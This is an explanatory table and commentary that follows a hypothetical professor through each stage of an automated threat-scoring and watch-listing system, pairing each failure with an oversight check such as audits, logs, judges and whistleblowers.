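| Defining a threat | An official adds "undermining readiness" to the criteria | The statute that excludes lawful criticism |
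| Gathering records | Her calls pass from a foreign intelligence system into a domestic file | The separation rule and the record of the transfer |
| Learning from examples | An analyst has wrongly labelled two aid workers as enemy agents | An inspector's audit of the examples |
| Scoring | Her calls resemble theirs, so she gets 7 for hostility and 4 for power, a total of 28 | A test with fictitious researchers who make similar calls |
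| Setting a threshold | An officer lowers it from 30 to 25 to produce more names | The log, if an outsider reads it |
| Ranking | The reviewer sees her name but not those of similar colleagues below the threshold | A rule that reviewers also see comparable files |
| Human review | The reviewer approves her file in two minutes | The minimum time and the check on rejection rates |
| Action | The ministry puts her on a watch list and a funding office drops her grant | A judge before the listing, or an appeal, a committee or a whistleblower afterwards |

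Auditing the training examples would do the most good, because the aid workers mislabelled as threats raise the score of everyone who makes similar phone calls. The judge is the best protection for the professor herself, because the ministry could produce only a number and a list of calls if asked what she had done. If the judge approved the listing anyway, the professor's protection would depend on her finding out about it, and the lost grant might be her only clue.

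If the minister wanted the professor on the list, fewer of these checks would work. He could appoint a friendly inspector, tell the reviewers what he expected and leave the log unread. The professor would need help from people the minister could not dismiss, such as the judge or opposition members of the committee, or from an engineer willing to risk her own career.
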